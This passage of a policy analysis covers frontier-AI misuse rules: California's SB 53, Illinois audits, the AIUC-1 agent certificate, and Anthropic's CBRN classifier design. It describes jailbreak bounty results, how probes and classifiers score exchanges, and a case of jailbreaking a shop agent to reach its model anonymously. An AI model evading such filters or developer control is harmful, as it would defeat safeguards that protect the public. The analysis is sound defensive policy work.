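| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
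| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out certain harmful acts without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

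The definition excludes information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This is a legal version of marginal risk, with a stricter baseline than most. A provider can cite a library or a search engine to show that its model adds nothing, but it can't cite a rival's model, so a series of companies cannot each excuse a release by pointing to the one before. A model that assembled scattered public facts into a workable plan would probably not qualify for the exclusion, because the plan itself was not public in a "substantially similar form".

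SB 53 covers cyberattacks much more narrowly than weapons. Its clause on cyberattacks applies only if the model itself engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and that conduct must be a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, but chooses the hospitals to attack, reads the results and decides what to do next, the criminal is supervising the attack. The clause then doesn't apply, even if the attack causes $2 billion of damage, and neither does the clause on expert help, which covers only weapons.

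SB 53 is harder to apply when a criminal gives an AI agent a list of hospitals, tells it to break into their systems and returns two days later. A prosecutor could argue that a single instruction isn't meaningful supervision. The developer could answer that a person chose the aim and the targets and could have stopped the attack at any time. The law doesn't define "meaningful", so a court would have to decide how much a person can leave to the model before the law applies.

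The definition could be read more broadly, with "oversight" meaning supervision by someone responsible, such as the developer, so that an attacker's instructions don't count. The legislature's findings give this reading some support, since they list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction. But the next clause of the definition refers to the model's "frontier developer or user", so the drafters named particular people when they meant them. The narrower reading therefore seems better. It excludes cyber misuse directed by a person, which is how such misuse has usually happened. The EU's Code covers such misuse because its definition of cyber offence includes enabling other people's attacks.

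The definition is narrower still because the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand separate attacks that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. A provider can cover such attacks in its framework, but the laws don't require it to.

### What companies must publish and report

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which corresponds to the safety frameworks that several providers had already published voluntarily. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters. For misuse, the most important are:

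- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that follow when a model reaches one
- how the company reviews those safeguards before it releases a model
- its use of outsiders to test both the risk and the safeguards
- the protection of unreleased weights

SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these, so it doesn't require a filter or an account check. It also contains no general ban on releasing a model whose risk is too high. A company that has signed the EU's Code may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, but in California a company faces an equivalent restraint only if it writes one into its framework.

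Federal guidance could still gain some force through these laws. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and the institute's guidelines are an obvious candidate if NIST completes them. But a company only has to describe its approach, so a statement such as "we consider relevant standards where appropriate" might be enough.

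When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the removals as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

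California requires companies to report fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its most dangerous model if nobody had yet been harmed. It also would not have to report that a group had tried for months to get help with a pathogen if its filters stopped them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis of the bill that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also means officials do not learn about near misses, which are likely to be far more common than catastrophes.

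Employees are another source of information. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also let them report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. These employees can read documents that the public sees only in extracts, so they may notice a broken promise long before an official does.

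The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, whereas the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million. A state could allege several violations at once, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its report faces no fine under it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Illinois's law also gives private citizens no right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

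### Audits in Illinois and voluntary schemes

Illinois is the first state to require an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can insist that they stay on its premises and are not copied.

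The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too. In the EU, the AI Office receives signatories' frameworks in full.

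The law requires the auditor to examine compliance, but not to judge whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for the danger. If a framework sets its threshold for biological risk too high, the company can stay below it, install no extra safeguards and still pass. The audit is useful, though, because it makes the company's statements more believable.

Finding auditors may also be difficult. Latham & Watkins expects traditional audit firms to often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Private certificates such as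 AIUC-1 already exist without such laws.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It could not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts a substitute only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

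### What publishing a framework achieves

The argument for disclosure starts from the weakness the institute admitted. If nobody can yet reliably measure whether a safeguard is adequate, a legislature that writes a particular safeguard into law may choose badly and take years to correct the mistake. A company that publishes a framework can change its techniques as the field develops, and outsiders can still hold it to what it published.

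Legal force also changes the consequences of breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to share evaluation results. When such a promise is voluntary, the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework or for making a materially false statement about complying with it. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

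Disclosure also allows comparison. Once one company commits to a demanding practice, others find it harder to argue that the practice is impossible. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent meant that the framework did not mention a practice, and 100 per cent that it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed all the results.

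Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total:

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
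| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Its overall score would be

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 54 per cent,

three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where the necessary practices are familiar from other industries. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored nothing on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. The Illinois auditors, who must examine internal controls, could make a real difference here.

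These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company can score well with a framework it ignores or badly despite having good safeguards. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present without judging whether it was well designed, so a threshold set far too high could still earn points. Some of the scoring was a matter of judgement, and other rankings differ. Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here but well behind it in AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, since frontier AI is much younger than aviation. But the frameworks' vagueness is hard to explain away because it is visible in the texts themselves. All twelve companies scored below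 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept.

SB 53 may make the vagueness worse. Suppose one company promises to withhold a model if novices using it complete half of a set of stand-in laboratory tasks, while another promises to consider appropriate measures if the risk becomes severe. A single test result could prove that the first company broke its promise, but it would be very difficult to prove that the second had. The company with the clearer commitment therefore faces a greater risk of a fine, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove the number from the next version of the commitment.

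A company can also separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, after the researchers finished their assessment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. California can require a company to explain a change to its legal framework, but it cannot stop the company from lowering its own standard.

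On balance, the case for compulsory publication is good, mainly because it costs little and most leading companies were already publishing something. There is far less reason to think that publication alone prevents misuse. The state laws lack a minimum standard for what a framework must contain, such as thresholds that an outsider can measure, which the EU's Code requires. Legislators could start with commitments that at least one company has already made, although nobody has shown that a single company could keep all of them at once.

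## AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents

The American state laws place no duties on a company that only builds products on someone else's model. Many such companies now sell AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a payment system. Business customers want some assurance before they connect an agent to their data, and AIUC-1 is a voluntary certificate for these agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025, according to cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

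AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society group contains only two, F001 on cyber misuse and F002 on catastrophic misuse.

### What F001 and F002 require

AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission includes the official text of the AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026. Requirement F001 reads: "Implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled misuse for cyber attacks and exploitation." Requirement F002 has the same form but covers "catastrophic system misuse" and names the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have.

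| | Should | May |
|---|---|---|
| F001 | Results of the model developer's tests of offensive cyber capabilities and mitigations | Detecting and blocking requests for malicious code, attack plans or help with exploiting flaws |
| F002 | Results of the model developer's tests of CBRN capabilities and mitigations | Monitoring conversations for signs of weapons development, with real-time alerts |

The "may" controls appear to be optional. AIUC describes one from elsewhere in the text, human approval for an agent's sensitive actions, as a supplemental control that a company can select. If so, the only thing a company should have under F002 is a document from another company, and its own monitoring is optional.

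It is unclear from the July text whether F001 and F002 are mandatory. AIUC's online registry lists which requirements are mandatory and what evidence an auditor looks for. Which requirements apply also depends on the agent. In its submission, AIUC calls several other requirements optional, such as a quality management system, but not F001 or F002. This is weak evidence that they are mandatory, since the submission barely discusses them.

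Because the requirement is to "implement or document" guardrails, a company that builds none of its own can apparently comply by documenting those that the model's developer built. Zeltser reads the certificate this way too, and warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society groups. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which paraphrases the January 2026 version, describes guardrails as "implemented and documented". A buyer who relied on that summary would expect a working guardrail that the July text doesn't require.

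The obvious document to file is the developer's model report, the account of safety tests published with a new model. These reports vary in quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent ones and found all of them weak on examples of the test material and on the conditions under which testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Without those details, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran a test but can't judge its quality.

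Some reports also leave out part of what F002 covers. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the company had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities, and that the model's biology capabilities significantly exceeded those of human experts. A company that built an agent on Grok 4 could file this card as its evidence, with no test results for two of the four fields and an alarming result for a third. F002 sets no result that a model has to achieve, so it is unclear from the text whether either problem would matter.

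The best argument against relying on such evidence comes from AIUC, which told the Financial Stability Board in a submission that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is appropriately controlled. Yet the only "should" item under F001 and F002 is an assessment of the underlying model.

### How a company gets the certificate

A company first decides which agent to submit. Joe Sigman of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, described the remaining steps in June 2026. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material.

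Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says the certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. This process examines the product much more directly than an audit of the company's paperwork would.

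The regular tests don't specifically cover F001 or F002, however. AIUC-1 requires outside testing at least every quarter in six places:

- resistance to adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks (B001)
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content, deception and high-risk advice (C010)
- answers outside the agent's intended scope (C011)
- other high-risk outputs that the company has defined for itself (C012)
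- invented facts (D002)
- unauthorised use of tools (D004)

None of these belongs to the society group, and none mentions weapons or cyberattacks by the agent's users. A company could add both subjects to its own list of risks under C012, and a tester might treat instructions for a weapon as high-risk advice under C010. The jailbreak tests also help indirectly, since an agent that sticks to its instructions is harder to misuse for any purpose. But a company can hold the certificate without anyone checking whether its agent helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

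AIUC revises the text every quarter, so the next release was due in mid-October 2026. The revisions can be substantial. Between January and July, AIUC added requirements on leaked passwords and on security flaws in code that agents write. Both are meant to protect the customer's own systems, which is what buyers are paying for.

### A customer-service agent built on Larch

Suppose a company called Tern sells an agent to online shops. The agent answers customers' questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. Tern built it on Larch, the invented model from the discussion of the EU's Code, and uses Larch through the provider's hosted service.

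Tern inherits the refusal training, because it is part of the model. It also benefits from the provider's filter if that runs on the service Tern buys. The biology functions that the provider restricts to vetted laboratories stay closed to Tern and its customers. But the provider's account checks lose most of their value, because they cover Tern and not the shoppers who use its agent. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, made the general point in comments on the federal misuse guidance that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to downstream applications.

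Tern can also make things worse. It could weaken Larch's refusals by retraining the model on old customer conversations, or connect it to a tool that the provider never tested it with. AIUC-1 addresses this reasonably well in E004, under which a company should name the person who approves a new model, a major change to the agent's instructions, or the addition or removal of a guardrail. This leaves a record of who made a bad decision, though it doesn't prevent one.

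The most useful safeguard Tern can add is to block requests outside the agent's intended scope, as C004 says a company should. If the agent discusses only orders, deliveries and refunds, it will decline both a question about growing bacteria and a request to write malicious software because they are out of scope. Nobody at Tern needs to know enough microbiology to judge whether the question is dangerous. The restriction places almost no burden on legitimate users, who don't need a shoe shop's help with laboratory work. Tern can also limit the agent to a few approved tools and cap the refunds it can issue.

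| Safeguard | Tern's position | What Tern can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inherits it, and can weaken it by retraining | Which version of Larch it uses and whether it has retrained it |
| Provider's filter | Inherits it, but cannot inspect it | What the provider has promised and published |
| Checks on users | Largely lacks them, since the shops deal with the shoppers | Logs of conversations |
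| Limits on topics | Adds them | Results of the quarterly scope tests |
| Limits on tools | Adds them | Configuration, records of tool use and quarterly test results |

Tern can't prove how much Larch would help someone make a biological weapon, and Larch's provider has already had to study the question. If Tern were required to repeat that study, it would probably pay a consultant to summarise the provider's report.

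The agent's marginal risk is also small in most cases, because someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from a shop's chat window if they can use Larch directly. The exception is when Larch's provider requires an account and the shop doesn't. A shopper who jailbreaks the agent can then use Larch anonymously, and the provider can suspend only Tern.

So Tern can reasonably be required to keep its agent from giving people unguarded access to Larch, but requiring it to assess weapons risk makes little sense. Tern should keep the agent to its job, leave the provider's safeguards in place and tell the provider about serious attempts at misuse. AIUC-1's other requirements cover most of the first two duties. F001 and F002 don't mention reports to the provider, though these would help because only the provider can compare attempts across many products.

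Tern also chooses which model to buy, but AIUC-1 sets surprisingly few requirements for this choice. Under E006, a company examines how its model supplier handles data, security and legal compliance. E006 doesn't mention the supplier's safeguards against misuse. If it did, Tern would have to read the test results before signing a contract, when it could still choose another model.

The answer would be different for a company whose agent writes and runs code, or helps scientists plan experiments. Such an agent can't decline all technical requests, because technical work is its purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, treats technical safeguards against misuse as measures that both developers and downstream companies can put in place. It would be reasonable to change AIUC's "may" controls to "should"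 controls for these products, so that a company selling a coding agent had to look for attacks in its own traffic. The July text uses the same wording for a coding agent as for Tern's agent.

### Two other frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and processes. Accredited certification bodies check compliance. Zeltser notes that the standard covers the management system, not the behaviour of a particular agent. Tern could earn an ISO certificate for careful management even if no outsider had tried to get its agent to write malware. Sigman presents ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary, but his firm sells AIUC-1 audits and so has an interest in that view.

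The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, divides the work by role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover 18 areas of control for companies that develop models for others to build on. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* are for auditors of companies in Tern's position. This division suits misuse better than a single list does, because the company that trained a model can be asked to test its biology skills, and the company that sells an agent can be asked to limit its topics. In late 2025 the Alliance also invited comments on *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, a draft comparison meant to help holders of the certificate meet the matrix as well.

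### Who checks the checker

Zeltser thinks the certificate is useful evidence that someone tested an agent's controls, but he has three objections to its design. One is that its scope is vague. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data the audit covers. Tern could certify its refund agent and advertise the certificate beside a more powerful product. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined.

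AIUC seems to accept the principle. It proposed a definition of an AI agent for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and argued that an assessment should identify the models, instructions, tools and permissions involved. Buyers would benefit if every certificate listed them.

Zeltser also objects that the seller chooses its auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one. He says promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older attestation of service companies' controls. The Illinois law has the same problem because developers will hire their own auditors, although it bars financial ties between them.

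Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors and, according to Sigman, helps applicants prepare. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC earns more when more companies pass, and no outside body accredits it.

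AIUC's founders reply, as Zeltser reports, that the insurance gives the company a financial reason to be strict, because it will suffer if bad agents it has certified cause losses. In its submission, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and said that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance companies could create "correlated false confidence".

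The insurance argument is good in principle, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay claims, while a ratings agency loses only its reputation. In practice, its strength depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, describes an arrangement in which AIUC prices the risk, binds the cover and keeps a commission, while another party seems to be liable for claims. AIUC's commission may partly depend on how low the losses are, which would still give it a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than having to pay the claims itself.

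Even an insurer that paid every claim would have little reason to worry about catastrophic misuse. Suppose Tern's policy pays at most $10 million, and there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that its agent contributes to an attack causing $1 billion of damage. The insurer's expected cost is

$10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $10 a year,

while the expected damage to society is $1,000 a year, a hundred times as much. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 claim over mistaken refunds, the expected cost of those claims is $10,000 a year. A sensible insurer would spend its testing budget on the refunds. The victims of an attack would also have to trace it back to Tern's agent before they could claim anything, which may be impossible if the attacker used several models.

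Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to test for frequent losses that a customer will notice and claim for, but much less reason to test for the harms in F001 and F002. AIUC could narrow this gap with little extra work by adding a few plainly harmful weapons and hacking requests to the scope tests it already runs every quarter. For an agent like Tern's, the tester would only need to check that the agent declined them.

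## Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons

Tern, the invented company that sells an agent to online shops, relies on a filter that it did not build and cannot inspect. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put such filters on their most capable hosted models. The companies could no longer rule out that their models would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though neither had shown that its model would.

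### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which meant the company trained them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and guarded their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Under the policy set out in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must move a model up a level unless it has established that the model is far enough below the capability threshold. It had not established this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 without knowing whether the model needed it.

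Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3 as covering both misuse and the theft of model weights. Against misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. Some users are exempt from the blocking. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company wanted to stop only the worst misuses and that it removes users who keep trying to jailbreak the model. Anthropic also pays people who report universal jailbreaks. When the article appeared, the programme had found one, which Anthropic had patched, and the finder had received $25,000.

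OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and read a user's files. In *ChatGPT agent*, the system card (safety report) published with the product, OpenAI rated the system "High" in biology and chemistry but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could provide meaningful help. *Risky Business*, by the non-profit NTI, explains that the rating refers to the risk that a novice could create a biological agent capable of severe harm. OpenAI then gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating, according to the system card *GPT-5*.

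Precautions like these are hard to reverse because it would take many experiments to show convincingly that a model doesn't help novices, while one good experiment can show that it does. Each new model is also usually more capable than the last. By October 2026, even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, had the filters.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one of which, CB-1, concerns existing weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. That wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

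Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2, which concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could save a competent team a year of work and still be a poor substitute for a world-leading virologist.

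In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the field didn't notice. These faults also frustrate legitimate scientists, which gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to fix them, so the faults are unlikely to keep later models below the CB-2 threshold for long.

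The thresholds don't fully explain which filter a model gets. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 on the same side of both, yet gives them different safeguards:

| Model | Safeguards for biology |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Filters against help with known weapons |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Broader filters that also limit biology research with both good and harmful uses |
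| Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) | Access for vetted users only, with safeguards designed to support their work |

An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that Anthropic's judgement relies largely on subjective evidence. The company let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The objection is strong because a finding that a model has "weak novel ideation" depends heavily on who did the testing and what they expected. Anthropic also expresses less confidence than before. According to the digest, it considered the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible", but dropped the word "very" for Mythos 5.1.

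### How a classifier works

To build a classifier of the kind Anthropic uses, staff first write rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and what it should allow. The company calls this set of rules a constitution. It might allow questions about how vaccines work and block help with producing a dangerous pathogen.

A language model then writes many synthetic requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless. These are necessary because real attempts to build a weapon are too rare to learn from. Engineers train a smaller language model on these examples to score how likely any exchange is to be harmful.

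Next the engineers choose the score at which the filter acts. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off so that the filter would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. If testers find a gap, or users complain, staff can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and train the classifier again.

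*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published design, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. Neither checked the two together, although an answer can look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each part of the answer alongside the request and can stop the answer partway through. This worked better but cost about 50 per cent more to run.

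Running a cheap check before the more expensive classifier recovered the extra cost. The cheap check doesn't block anything itself and only passes doubtful exchanges to the second classifier, so it can be oversensitive.

Their cheapest check is a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read. The probe multiplies each number (a) by a fixed weight (w) learned in training and adds up the results, plus a constant (b):

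score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

Since the model has already computed the numbers, the extra work is tiny. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, the researchers' formula gives

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. A single odd word can raise the score, so the system averages the score over neighbouring tokens before acting.

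When the averaged score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to be wrong about the same exchanges than two separate classifiers are.

In December 2025 the researchers ran this system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would have refused about 500.

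### Cost and resistance to attack

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by offering red-teamers bounties for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. Language models graded the answers against a checklist for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points as one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues instructed their grader to look for concrete steps and correct technical context as well as keywords. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

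| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer (2025) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

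The reduction in computing is the most convincing result. The original system of January 2025 added 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. If the 2025 design in the table also added 23 per cent, the newest one would add about 0.8 per cent (0.23 × 0.035). This estimate is rough because the researchers rebuilt the older design for their comparison, but it suggests that a large provider can no longer cite running costs as a reason for having no filter.

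The evidence on resistance is thinner because the counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate of 0.01871 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in the roughly 198,000 attempts against the newest system. If each attempt had the same chance of success, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. So luck could explain the difference, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

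Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a jailbreak that got past it on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, and a serious group could easily spare that time. The filter may protect better by exposing the search, since attackers normally fail many times before they succeed and the provider can see those attempts.

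### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, which makes 100 a day. The filter catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges. All these numbers are invented, though the last matches the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest design. Each day the filter then produces

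- 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags
- 99,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

and the share of flags that are correct is

95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19 per cent,

or about one in 527. A filter that caught every dangerous request would add only five correct flags a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, some 500 times lower.

This matters little if the filter only blocks the answer. Most of the 50,000 people lose a minute and try something else, and 95 attempts fail.

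If human reviewers spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, the company would need about 520 of them working eight hours a day. Each would read 96 conversations a day and see a real case roughly once every five or six working days, by which time many would have stopped paying attention.

A further automated check makes review practical. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 1 per cent of the false alarms. Reviewers then receive about 86 real cases and 500 innocent ones, which is work for six or seven people. They don't see the other nine or ten real attempts, but the filter has already blocked those. The calculation assumes that the new check doesn't repeat the filter's mistakes. If both react to the word "anthrax", for example, the new check will remove few of the false alarms.

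Given these numbers, automatic reporting to the police would be a bad rule. It would send them the details of 50,000 innocent exchanges a day, more than 18 million a year. Even after the further check, about six in seven reports would be false. A provider can reasonably be required to report a serious attempt, but only after a person has read the exchange and looked at the account's other activity.

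Checking an account's history also has a weakness, because false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A virologist may trigger the filter every working day, and a system that looks for persistence would see a pattern similar to that of someone who keeps trying to get past the filter.

### Biologists whose work the filter blocks

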